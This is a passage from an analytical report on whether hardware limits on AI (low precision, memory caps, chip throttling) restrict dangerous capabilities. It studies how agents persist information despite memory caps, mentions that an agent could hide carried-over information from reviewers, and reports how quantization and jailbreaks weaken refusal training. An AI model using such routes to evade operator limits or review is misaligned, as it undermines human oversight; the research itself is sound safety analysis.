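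A regulator who wanted to limit ability by restricting precision would therefore also have to cap the total number of bits, and perhaps the computing power for training. Under Trazzi and Yampolskiy's 10-gigabit storage limit, for example, cutting the precision from 4 bits to 1.58 would allow about 6.3 billion weights instead of 2.5 billion. Most of the restriction on ability would come from the storage cap, and the developer would pick whichever precision gave the most capable model.

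## What a small memory prevents an agent from doing

A developer limited to coarse weights can compensate by using more of them, so a cap on total memory is harder to get around than a cap on precision. How much a memory cap restricts an agent depends on its task. Theory shows that a machine can compute almost anything with very little memory if it has enough time, but that it can't always learn with so little.

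### Computing with five states

In the 1980s the computer scientist David Barrington tried to prove that machines with only a few memory states are weak, but found that they are surprisingly powerful. His theorem concerns formulas built from AND, OR and NOT gates, in which each AND or OR gate has two inputs. *NC1 and Barrington's Theorem* (Barrington, 2019) shows that five memory states are enough to evaluate any such formula of depth d in at most 4ᵈ steps. A formula of depth 10 can have 1,024 inputs, and the machine would need at most about a million steps to evaluate it.

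Suppose a machine uses the five cups from the earlier example to find out whether two inputs are both 1. Shuffle P moves the last cup to the front and every other cup one place to the right. Shuffle Q moves the cups in places 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to places 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. The machine does P if the first input is 1, then Q if the second input is 1. Next it undoes P if the first input is 1, then undoes Q if the second is 1.

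If only one input is 1, the shuffle and its reversal cancel out, and the cups return to A B C D E. If both are 1, the reversals come in the wrong order to cancel, and the cups end up as D C A E B. The machine only has to follow cup A, which finishes in third place if both inputs are 1 and in first place otherwise. Cup A can be in five places, so the machine needs five states.

The leftover shuffle again moves every cup, so it can serve as the input signal for the next gate. Each AND gate runs the steps for both of its inputs twice, so an extra layer can multiply the number of steps by four. Three cups are not enough for this trick. Barrington showed that with three, even a plain AND of many inputs takes more steps than any fixed power of the number of inputs. According to *Lecture 2* (Rao, 2022), it is an open question whether four cups would be enough.

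The theorem's five states don't include the list of instructions or the machine's place in it, so the result is less extreme than it sounds. The machine needs another 20 bits to track its place in a list of a million instructions. It can also reread any input at any time, which matters a great deal for learning.

### Recomputing instead of remembering

Barrington's theorem is practical only for shallow formulas, since a depth of 100 would take up to 4¹⁰⁰ steps. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proved a more general result, that a computation of t steps needs only about √(t log t) memory cells. For a trillion steps, that is about 6 million cells, ignoring constants. The previous best method, from the 1970s, needed about t / log t, or 25 billion.

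Williams divides the computation into blocks of steps, each of which needs the results of only a few earlier blocks. The machine recomputes those results whenever it needs them instead of storing them all, using a method by James Cook and Ian Mertz that keeps the intermediate values in very little space. BLOG@CACM's *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* points out that memory, unlike time, can be reused.

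A trillion steps, split into blocks of about 6 million, make roughly 160,000 blocks. If every block needed two earlier ones and the machine recomputed both, the work could double as many as 160,000 times, and no computer could finish it.

Williams proved the theorem for multitape Turing machines, a simple theoretical model of a computer that moves along strips of memory. Nobody has extended it to every machine that can jump to any memory address, but it covers those whose memory accesses are easy to work out in advance. An ordinary neural network qualifies because it uses the same weights in the same order for every input, although a mixture-of-experts model chooses some of its weights based on the input.

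Later work has reduced the memory further in some cases. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) gives a simulation that needs less free space than Williams's because it borrows "catalytic" memory, which is already full of other data that the machine must restore exactly. A regulator who measured only a machine's free memory would therefore underestimate what it could do. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a simulation of one-tape machines in space proportional to the two-fifths power of the time. For a trillion steps, that is about 63,000 cells, ignoring constants, compared with a million for the square-root method that researchers had used for such machines since the 1960s.

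Small memories can still be a useful limit despite these results, because an attacker can't use a method that takes longer than the age of the universe. But a single paper cut the memory that a long computation was thought to need by a factor of about 4,000, much as von Neumann's multiplexing had cut the redundancy needed for reliability. Many programs can also save memory in ways that take much less time than these general methods, such as streaming a model's weights from a disk.

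### Why learning is different

*Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) provides the best theoretical support for memory limits. It concerns parity learning, in which a learner must discover a secret string of n bits from examples. Each example consists of a random n-bit string and one more bit, which is 1 if the random and secret strings both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, and 0 if that number is even.

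Suppose the secret is 101. The string 110 gives 1, 011 gives 1 and 111 gives 0. The first and third strings differ only in the last bit but give different answers, so the secret's last bit must be 1. The second string then shows that the secret's middle bit is 0, and the first string shows that its first bit is 1.

A learner can find a 1,000-bit secret by collecting about 1,000 examples and solving them as a set of equations, but storing them takes about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. A learner with hardly any memory could instead guess secrets one at a time and check each against new examples, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible secrets. Raz proved that for an n-bit secret, any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory, which is 5 kilobytes here, needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n.

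No comparable result is known for computing. For the logic problem SAT, researchers have proved only that an algorithm with too little memory needs somewhat more than linear time. Raz attributes the difference to how each theory defines memory. In the theory of computing, the machine can reread its input at any time, and the storage holding that input doesn't count as memory. A learner sees each example once and loses it unless it stores it. It can always get another example that is equally informative, but it can't get the same one again.

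Small-memory machines rely on recomputing what they can't store, but a learner can't recompute an example it no longer has. Seeing the examples again weakens the barrier. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) cites a result by Garg, Raz and Tal for learners that go through the same examples twice. If their memory is well below n^1.5 bits, the number of examples they need still grows exponentially, but in √n instead of n. A learner that can store the examples in a file and reread them without limit has only an ordinary computing problem to solve.

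The barrier holds only if nothing outside the model stores what the agent has seen. A context window of 8,000 tokens can hold at most about 136,000 bits, at 17 bits per token. The key-value cache adds no information, since the model calculates it from the tokens. Raz's limit for a secret of 2,000 bits is 160,000 bits, so an agent with only that context window would be below it. Giving the agent a half-megabyte text file for storage would be enough to remove the barrier.

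Raz also describes a practical use, in which two people encrypt messages with a shared secret string that an eavesdropper with too little memory can't work out, however much computing power it has. A million-bit secret would protect against an attacker with less than 5 GB of memory. This is one of the few cases in which limited memory provably blocks something an attacker might want to do, but the proof doesn't cover an eavesdropper that can save the traffic to a disk.

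### How far the barrier extends

Parity is unusually hard to learn because a few examples give almost no information about the next answer. With most skills, partial knowledge is more useful. For example, someone who has learned half of a language can already understand many sentences.

Results on optimisation, which includes training a neural network, are more mixed. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems*, study a search for a small target hidden in a d-dimensional ball. After each guess, the searcher learns a direction that separates the guess from the target. How much memory matters depends on how small the target is compared with the ball.

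With 10,000 dimensions and a target at least a hundredth as wide as the ball, extra memory doesn't help, because gradient descent, the low-memory method behind most neural network training, needs as few guesses as any other method. For a target a thousandth as wide, gradient descent needs on the order of a million guesses and 69,000 bits of memory. Methods that remember the earlier directions need about 69,000 guesses but 690 million bits. Gradient descent therefore needs about 14 times as many guesses but a ten-thousandth of the memory. These figures ignore constant factors.

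Yu and Blanchard's own theorem covers still smaller targets, for which too little memory makes the number of guesses grow exponentially with a power of the dimension. It applies only to targets of relative size e⁻ᵈ or smaller, where d is the dimension. For 10,000 dimensions, that number has more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point. Training a neural network requires far less accuracy, so a regulator could not rely on this theorem to limit it.

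The related problem of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface has a sharper threshold at more ordinary accuracies. Menart, Nikolov and Shamir (2026), in *Stronger Memory-Query Tradeoffs for Convex Optimization*, proved that in d dimensions, a method that makes no random choices needs about d² bits of memory to reach the minimum of about d queries. With slightly less memory, it needs at least d^(4/3) queries. In 10,000 dimensions, that raises the number of queries from about 10,000 to at least 215,000, leaving out logarithmic factors. A slowdown of about 20 times is significant, but a developer could make up for it with more chips or more time.

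*Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) considers a learner that resembles an agent working in separate sessions. It must find out which of K options are good, and it fixes its plan for each batch of trials before the batch begins. If it carries W bits of memory between batches, it can carry at most B × W bits in total over B batches. Doing well requires about K bits, so a learner with 10,000 options and 20 bits of memory would need on the order of 500 batches.

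That bound is restrictive only because 20 bits is so little memory. A note of 1,000 tokens can hold up to 17,000 bits, enough to mark each of the 10,000 options as good or bad. The *OpenAI Math Collection* also contains new lower bounds on the memory and examples needed for a form of regression, in which the learner must recover a rule from exact numerical data. This brings the theory closer to ordinary machine learning, since regression is far more common in practice than parity.

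### Agents that rewrite their own notes

Engineers have built language-model agents with small working memories mainly to save money and to handle very long texts. *MemAgent* (2025) describes one with a context window of 8,000 tokens. It reads a long text in pieces, rewriting a short memory after each piece and carrying it to the next. The agent learned what to keep through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. After training on texts of about 60,000 tokens, it could work with texts of up to 3.5 million, more than 400 times its window. The experiments showed that reinforcement learning was critical to this result.

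The small window even reduces the computation the task requires, which is the opposite of what a safety limit should do. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of 3.5 million tokens requires about 6 trillion comparisons in each attention layer. If an 8,000-token window leaves room for 5,000 new tokens at a time, the agent needs 700 passes and about 22 billion comparisons per layer, roughly 270 times fewer.

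The method works because the agent knows the question before it starts to read. Suppose instead that it reads 100,000 random ten-digit telephone numbers and only then learns which one it must report. The numbers contain about 3.3 million bits. A window of 8,000 tokens can hold about 4% of them, and no training could raise that limit. But if the agent can reread the list, it only has to look for one number.

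*MEM1* (2025) applies the same idea to agents that search the web. At each step the agent sees the question, its previous summary, its last search and the results. It then writes a new summary, labelled "persistent memory" in its instructions, and the older text is removed. On a task that combined 16 questions, each requiring several searches, a MEM1 agent with 7 billion weights performed 3.5 times as well as a standard model with 14 billion and used 3.7 times less memory. The comparison is partly unfair because only the MEM1 agent was trained for this kind of task. It is still relevant to memory limits because an operator who faces one can also train an agent to work within it.

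Another approach keeps the text outside the model. In 2025, Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab described recursive language models, which store the input as data in a program. The model writes code to search the input and calls copies of itself on the relevant parts. Their system handled inputs up to about a hundred times longer than the context window, and it also helped with shorter texts. On a test that required comparing many pairs of entries, GPT-5 scored below 0.1% when it read the text directly and 58% when it worked recursively. The text fit easily in GPT-5's window, so lack of space did not explain the low score.

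Many agents now use a simpler method called compaction. When the context window is nearly full, the agent or its software replaces older text with a summary. The summary leaves out details, and the agent may not realise later that it needs one of them. If the original files are still available, the agent can read them again.

### Where long tasks break down

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether a small working memory is the main obstacle to long tasks. If it were, agents would fail soon after their context windows filled up. The models ran a simulated vending machine, which involved ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each job is easy, but a single run could take more than 20 million tokens, far more than any of the models could see at once. The models had tools for keeping notes.

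Performance often got worse over time. Some agents forgot orders or misunderstood when a delivery would arrive, then went into loops from which they rarely recovered. But Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between when an agent failed and when its context window filled up. More often, the agents seem to have misjudged a situation and then kept building on the mistake. These were models from early 2025, and better models can fix poor judgement without more memory.

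More recent benchmarks are larger tests of the same kind. *AutoVend* (2026) lists a second version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year, and others in which an agent runs a supermarket or up to four online shops with a shared warehouse. AutoVend looks at how an agent's performance changes over time and as it takes on larger operations. Most of these tests mainly score how well the business does, so a poor result could come from bad memory, bad pricing or bad planning. To measure the effect of a memory cap, researchers would have to run the same model on the same business with different context windows, and with and without its notes.

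Long web searches would also be harder with a small memory. On BrowseComp, the NVIDIA model used about 140,000 tokens per attempt, far more than an 8,000-token window could hold. With a window that small, the agent would have to summarise at least 17 times during one search. MEM1 suggests that a trained agent could manage this, though it could lose details with each summary.

### Closing off external memory

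A cap on a chip's memory does not stop an agent from saving notes to a disk. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that removing old search results from the context window improved an agent's performance on an internal test by 29%. Adding a tool that let the agent save notes in files raised the improvement to 39% without enlarging the window.

Files are only the most obvious place to store information. A programming agent that has written half of a program can open the code the next day and see what remains to be done, even if it has no notes. An agent could also send itself an email, or leave a message on a website and find it later with a search engine. A memory limit is effective only if the operator deals with every such route.

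| Where information can persist | Example | What the agent loses if the operator closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Text the agent wrote earlier in the task | Long documents and long readable reasoning |
| Notes and databases | A list of passwords already tried | The ability to resume a task after a break |
| The work itself | Half-finished code, or comments in it | Any project that takes more than one session |
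| Running programs | Values stored in an open spreadsheet | Most tools that keep results between steps |
| People and other agents | An email asking a colleague for a reminder | Teamwork and most correspondence |
| The internet | A public post that the agent can search for | Posting, and any website that saves what visitors enter |
| Weights | Further training on the agent's own experience | Learning on the job |

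Some useful systems need none of these beyond a modest context window. A model that translates letters or sorts invoices can start afresh each time, so its operator can wipe the machine after every job and lose almost nothing. An agent that maintains a large program is at the other extreme, because wiping everything it changed would stop it from carrying information forward but would also delete its work.

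As a compromise, operators could let the agent change the code but have a person or another program approve every change, or let it keep one short note that people can read. Review also lets people see what the agent is trying to remember, which may be more useful than the reduction in memory. But review takes time, and people will read less carefully as the agent writes more. An agent might also carry information from one session to the next in a form that reviewers don't notice.

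Researchers in China built a test called MEMCUT and found that an agent's memory can falsely appear to have forgotten records that a user deleted, according to 新浪网's *删了聊天记录，AI就真能忘掉你的秘密吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report. If an agent has copied a deleted fact into a summary, for example, the operator has to find and delete the summary too. Restoring the whole machine to an earlier state is more reliable than deleting single records, as long as the agent couldn't send anything out.

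A memory limit is therefore quite different from a throttle built into a chip. The chip's designer can fix the size of a cache but can't control the disks, networks and people around it. Software and office procedures have to enforce most of the limit, and an AI that can break into computers might get round them.

### How much knowledge the weights hold

The remaining limit is on weight memory, which would restrict the information a model has stored before it starts a task. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information each weight can store. They trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights, using random data for the main measurement. Random data has no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. As the data grew, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits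 per weight.

Most of this work used models with 16-bit weights, so memorised data filled less than a quarter of the space. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight. This fits the earlier evidence that rounding weights to 4 bits does little damage, and suggests that limiting the number of weights restricts knowledge much more than limiting their precision.

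The measured number of bits a model can store per weight depends on the method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach but had models memorise random labels, and found about 0.78 bits per weight. This was the most the models stored in that experiment, and they may have been able to store more. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured about 2 bits per weight for simple facts, such as a person's date of birth. They estimated that a model with 7 billion weights could hold all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

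Under the stricter reading of Trazzi and Yampolskiy's storage limit, a model could have 2.5 billion weights, which would hold 9 billion bits at 3.6 bits per weight or about 2 billion at 0.78. Either amount is small compared with the internet but very large compared with any one piece of dangerous knowledge. A 200-page technical manual has about 400,000 letters. At roughly one bit per letter, it would fit into 110,000 weights by the higher figure or 510,000 by the lower. The model would have room for thousands of such manuals, so a cap on weights can't keep out a particular subject. The developer would have to leave that subject out of the training data.

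A model with few weights can also look up information its weights don't store. In 2021, DeepMind researchers built RETRO, a language model that searches a database of 2 trillion tokens while it writes. With 25 times fewer weights than GPT-3, it performed about as well on a standard test of text prediction. In 2022, Meta's Atlas, which has 11 billion weights and searches Wikipedia and other text, correctly answered 42% of a set of factual questions with only 64 training examples. That was about 3 points better than a Google model with 540 billion weights that could not look anything up.

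Neither system needed less memory in total. RETRO's database would take about 4 terabytes at 17 bits per token, hundreds of times as much as its weights. The knowledge had moved from the chip to cheaper storage, which a limit on the chip's memory doesn't restrict. An operator who wants to keep knowledge from a small model therefore has to restrict its searches as well as its weights, and an agent that can't search is of little use for research or programming.

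Looking things up makes up for missing facts much better than for missing skill. A person who has never studied mathematics can find a proof in a library and still not be able to understand it or adapt it to a new problem. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the model with 32 billion weights scored about 26 points higher on average than the one with 1.5 billion on maths, science and programming problems. Most of those problems require reasoning from information already in the question, so a search engine would probably close only a small part of the gap. A cap on weight memory is therefore more likely to limit a model's reasoning than its access to facts, though better training has been steadily improving how well small models reason.

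## Whether limits weaken dangerous abilities or the safeguards

A limit that makes an AI equally worse at everything is much like using a weaker model. A good limit reduces harm more than usefulness, a property called selectivity. It also has to leave the model's safety training intact, since a model that loses a little ability but stops refusing harmful requests has become more dangerous.

### Language models and other software

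Ma and Forzani's throttle slows language models much more than most other GPU programs. The one exception they found, FDTD3d, depends on shared memory, as a language model does when it reads a prompt. An operator could therefore throttle an AI on a shared chip and keep most of the other work running.

This doesn't show that the throttle slows dangerous AI tasks more than harmless ones. A chip runs a language model as a long series of multiplications on blocks of numbers, and the size of the blocks doesn't depend on what the text means. If one user sends a 4,096-token prompt for help with a tax return and another sends a prompt of the same length for help breaking into a bank, the chip processes both with essentially the same operations, so the throttle slows both equally.

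The throttle may also fail to limit harmful software that isn't a language model. A computer virus written by a model, for example, runs as an ordinary program, mostly on other people's machines, where the throttle has no effect.

### Hacking and ordinary programming

Researchers would have to test the same model on both dangerous and useful tasks, with and without a limit, to find out whether the limit weakens dangerous abilities more than useful ones. Very few have done this for low precision, and apparently nobody has for analog noise. The only tests of biological weapons skills at low precision seem to be quizzes given to models that had already been through a process to remove such knowledge.

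*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports one of the few hacking tests. Agents had to reproduce known software flaws by making a program crash in the same way as a reference example. On the four hardest tasks, an 8-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B succeeded four more times than the 16-bit version. On six easier tasks, the 8-bit version succeeded in 13 of 18 runs and the 16-bit version in 17 of 18. If precision made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large on the easier tasks about 18% of the time.

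The paper's tentative explanation is that rounding disrupts an agent's defensive working habits before it disrupts the agent's reasoning about the flaw. If so, low precision makes a hacking agent slightly less reliable but leaves intact the skill that makes it dangerous.

Harmless tasks show a similar pattern. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit agents in ten combinations of model and task. None of the differences in final score was clearly distinguishable from zero, and the 4-bit agent did slightly better in five of the ten. On one set of tasks, the 4-bit agent did worse on 33, better on 26 and equally well on 55. The paper warns that final scores hide other damage, so the 4-bit agents may still have made more mistakes along the way. *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) reports that in most cases 4-bit models wrote correct programs as often as the originals, although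 one rounding method did worse on complex tasks.

There is no sign so far that low precision reduces hacking ability more than ordinary ability, and little reason to expect it to. Rounding depends on the sizes of a weight and its neighbours, not on what the weight does, and hacking relies on many of the same skills as programming.

The best argument that limits weaken dangerous abilities selectively is that many dangerous tasks are long. Suppose a limit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99.5%. The success rate on a task of 10 steps falls from 99% to 95%, but on a task of 100 steps it falls from 90% to 61%. A limit like this would hinder a long cyberattack much more than a short email. But length is only loosely related to danger, so the limit would hinder long useful tasks just as much, such as repairing a large program or running a scientific study, and would leave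 short harmful tasks almost untouched.

### Removing dangerous material from training

Developers can target a particular ability more directly by leaving the relevant material out of training. Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro after its engineers noticed that the model was getting better at hacking during training. They traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, then removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

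Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choice. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

This reduction is modest. The earlier Kimi K3 scored 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, so the cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since that model. An attacker could probably recover some of the loss by making more attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, five attempts instead of three would raise the released model's score to about 94%. The real gain would be smaller, because the remaining failures are probably on the hardest tasks.

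The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This suggests that the model can still program well after the cuts. Measuring how selective the cuts were would also require the uncut version's score on the same test.

Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training, can be much more selective, at least on multiple-choice tests. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's activations while it runs. In a model with 7 billion weights, it lowered the score on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from 43.1% to 26.5%, and the score on general knowledge from 58.9% to 58.1%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost 92% of its above-guessing score on the hazardous questions and about 2% on the general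 ones.

Answering a quiz is much easier than carrying out an attack, so this result is weak evidence about agents. The method also doesn't change the weights, so it protects a model only while the operator keeps using it. If the material is filtered out of the training data instead, the operator has no safeguard to turn off. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) calls this filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

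Low precision can interfere with unlearning because some methods change the weights only slightly, and rounding can erase the change. In the 4-bit example from the beginning, 0.74 and 0.70 both round to 0.60, so moving a weight from one to the other would not change the rounded model's behavior. *KUDA* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues showing that rounding can bring back supposedly removed knowledge in this way. Models treated with KUDA's own unlearning method showed no consistent recovery of hazardous knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, although they became somewhat less useful at 4. A rule that required low precision could therefore undo a more selective safeguard, unless developers checked that the two worked together.

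### Refusals at low precision

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and rounding the model's weights can weaken this effect even when its writing seems as good as before. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In ten versions, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved. The table shows seven of these ten. AWQ and GPTQ are methods that use sample data to round weights to 4 bits, and Q2_K is a 2-bit format.

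| Model | Format | Change in answer quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | -68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | -62 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | -55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | -0.8 | -23 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | -1.5 | -16 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | -0.3 | -12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | -12 |

The quality score measures how closely an answer matches a reference text, which is a crude test of ability. A model with 1 billion weights that stops refusing may still be unable to help much with a weapon. The losses were smaller in the 3-billion-weight Llama than in the 1-billion-weight one, so larger models may be less affected.

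Other formats did much less damage. In GGUF, a family of formats popular on personal computers, refusals changed by less than 3 points at 5, 6 and 8 bits and in the common 4-bit version. However, Kadadekar's combined safety checks rejected one of the six models in the 4-bit version.

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, found almost no increase in harmful answers at lower precision. They gave 313 forbidden requests to six models at three levels of precision. The table shows the share of answers that an automatic grader marked as harmful.

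| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4% | 20.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 34.5% | 37.4% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B with refusals removed | 90.4% | 89.8% | 87.5% |

Four of the six models gave slightly fewer harmful answers at 4 bits than at 16, and the other two gave the same number. The high figures for the model with extra safety training are probably misleading. That model tends to point out that a request is illegal and then offer a safe alternative, and the grader often counts such long answers as harmful.

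Prosvirnin and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations just before they answered. They measured how well these activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones containing alarming words, and whether the activations tended towards compliance. At 4 bits, the safety margin shrank in all three ordinary Qwen models, even though their answers were no more harmful. A different set of attacks might therefore succeed more often, but the researchers did not test this directly.

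The model with its refusals removed changed in the opposite direction. At 4 bits it partly regained its internal recognition of danger, perhaps because rounding disrupted the precise edit that had removed it. This result and the return of unlearned knowledge both suggest that rounding tends to undo small, precise changes to a model, whether they made it safer or more dangerous.

### Rounding errors compared with random errors

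*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) helps explain why such studies disagree. Kaya tested three small chat models in two ways. In the first test, the model had to continue a reply that already began by agreeing to a harmful request. In the second, it received a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safety training, and wrote the whole reply itself. The table shows how many percentage points more often the 4-bit version complied.

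| Model | Answering a jailbreak | Continuing a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | -2.3 | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | -10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | -1.6 |

Only the 6.2-point increase and the 10.3-point decrease were statistically significant. The increase may be an underestimate, since Kaya estimated it at 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error, from their own reading of a sample of the replies.

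The 4-bit version of Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that were phrased like jailbreaks, so its apparent improvement in safety came from greater sensitivity to phrasing rather than better recognition of harm. At 8 bits, no model's overall rate changed significantly, but the verdict flipped on 3 to 10% of individual prompts in the reply-continuation test. A tester who looked at only a few examples could easily mistake these flips for a real effect.

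Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size would have the same effect. Some test versions contained the real rounding errors in shuffled order, and others contained random numbers of the same overall size. Six such versions of each model changed compliance by an average of only 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and -1.1 points for Llama. Reversing the sign of every real error seemed to reverse the effect, and doubling the errors increased it. The change in behaviour therefore depended on the pattern of errors, which differs between rounding methods. The common 4-bit GGUF format, for example, changed neither model's compliance.

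Checking how well a model predicts ordinary text would not reliably reveal the problem. When Kaya added only half of the real errors to Llama, the model's predictions hardly changed, but the share of jailbreaks it complied with had already fallen by 5.8 points.

These random versions are the closest available evidence on how fixed analog noise would affect refusals. The small averages are encouraging, but results varied between versions. Three versions of Llama with purely random errors complied 6.5, 0.3 and 0.8 points more often than the original. A developer might therefore have to test the refusals of each analog chip separately, whereas one careful test covers every copy of a digitally rounded model.

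Other kinds of noise may do more harm. Kaya cites two studies of this. In Peng and colleagues (2024), random changes to a model's weights left average safety intact only within a certain range. In Shahani and colleagues (2025), noise added to a model's activations weakened its safety training. Read noise on an analog chip disturbs activations in a broadly similar way, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

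### Preserving refusals while rounding

Developers can also use rounding to strengthen refusals. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) worked on models that had lost some of their safety training through fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular job. They noticed that a safe model's activations form separate groups for harmful and harmless requests, and that fine-tuning blurs the boundary between them.

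The method adjusts how an 8-bit version of the model rounds and scales its numbers. For harmless requests, it keeps the activations close to their original values so that the model stays useful. For harmful requests, it pushes the activations away from those for harmless requests, which makes the model more likely to refuse.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models fine-tuned on data containing up to 20% malicious examples. On average, the harmful score fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy on exam questions fell only from 47.9% to 47.2%. Repairing a model with 7 billion weights took less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The tests covered only damage from fine-tuning, so they don't establish that the method would also repair the losses Kadadekar found at 4 bits.

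*AQUA-LLM* (2025), a study of models that answer cybersecurity questions, had broadly similar results. Rounding to 4 bits without fine-tuning made models up to 16 times less robust to adversarial prompts. But among models fine-tuned for the task, the 4-bit versions were slightly more robust than the unrounded ones. On one set of questions, attacks succeeded 71.6% of the time against the 4-bit versions and 76.3% against the unrounded ones, so neither was close to safe.

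Low precision need not weaken refusals if developers test for the problem and correct it. A safety rule that required low precision would also have to require this testing. The rule could not rely on someone who wanted a model without refusals to correct the problem.

### Dangers that depend on speed or numbers

Throttling avoids most of these problems because it doesn't change the model's numbers. A throttled model refuses the same requests as before. Throttling can still slow down a safeguard that runs on the same chip, such as a second model that monitors the first. Ma and Forzani's control on shared memory could help, because an operator can apply it to some of a chip's cores and leave the others at full speed. But that control slows down reading prompts much more than writing text.

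Throttling a model protects against some kinds of harm more than others. The table assumes the model runs at a fifth of its normal speed.

| Danger | What determines the harm | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a guarded network | Whether the attack finishes before defenders react | More time to detect and stop it |
| Searching thousands of programs for flaws | How many flaws the model finds per day | A fifth as many per chip |
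| Sending personalised scam messages | How many people receive one | A fifth as many per chip |
| Planning a biological weapon | Whether one plan is correct | A short delay |
| Deleting a database | Whether one command runs | A delay of seconds |

Network attacks are a good case for throttling because they take many steps. British and American government testing bodies jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The later steps took longer and needed more specialist knowledge. If a similar attack took 10 hours at full speed, it would take up to 50 hours under the throttle. The delay would defeat the attack if defenders needed a day to notice it, but not if they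 needed a month.

Throttling also helps when harm grows with the number of attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Suppose attackers' models find 100 flaws a day and defenders can repair 30. Slowing the attackers to a fifth of their speed would cut the number they find to 20, which defenders could repair. But if the defenders also rely on AI and the throttle slows both sides equally, attackers would find 20 flaws a day while defenders repaired only 6. The limit therefore has to slow attackers more than defenders, and a chip can't do that unless someone decides whom to throttle.

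A model's speed hardly matters when a single good answer is enough to cause harm. A model that needs 50,000 tokens to plan a biological weapon would take about 17 minutes at 50 tokens a second and 83 minutes at 10. The extra hour is trivial compared with the weeks or months of laboratory work that would follow. To prevent this kind of harm, the model must lack the knowledge, refuse the request or be inaccessible to the person asking.

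Some dangers lie in between, because a model may need many attempts to find one answer that works. If each attempt takes 10 minutes and one in a thousand succeeds, a single machine needs about a week on average at full speed and five weeks at a fifth of that speed. A better model needs fewer attempts, so the same slowdown delays it by less time. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test within three attempts.

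## Whether a hardware limit lasts

A hardware limit can stop working because someone removes it or because users learn to work without the capability it restricts. Both have happened with NVIDIA's chips. Cryptocurrency miners removed a limit that slowed mining on their gaming cards, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading AI model on chips that lacked fast connections because of another limit. Neither limit was an AI safety measure, but both are useful evidence because people with money at stake spent months trying to get around them.

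### The mining limiter

In early 2021, gamers struggled to buy graphics cards because miners wanted the same cards to earn Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that at the time rewarded people for computing huge numbers of short codes called hashes. NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the card's hash rate by about half. Games would run at full speed, and miners could buy a separate line of cards.

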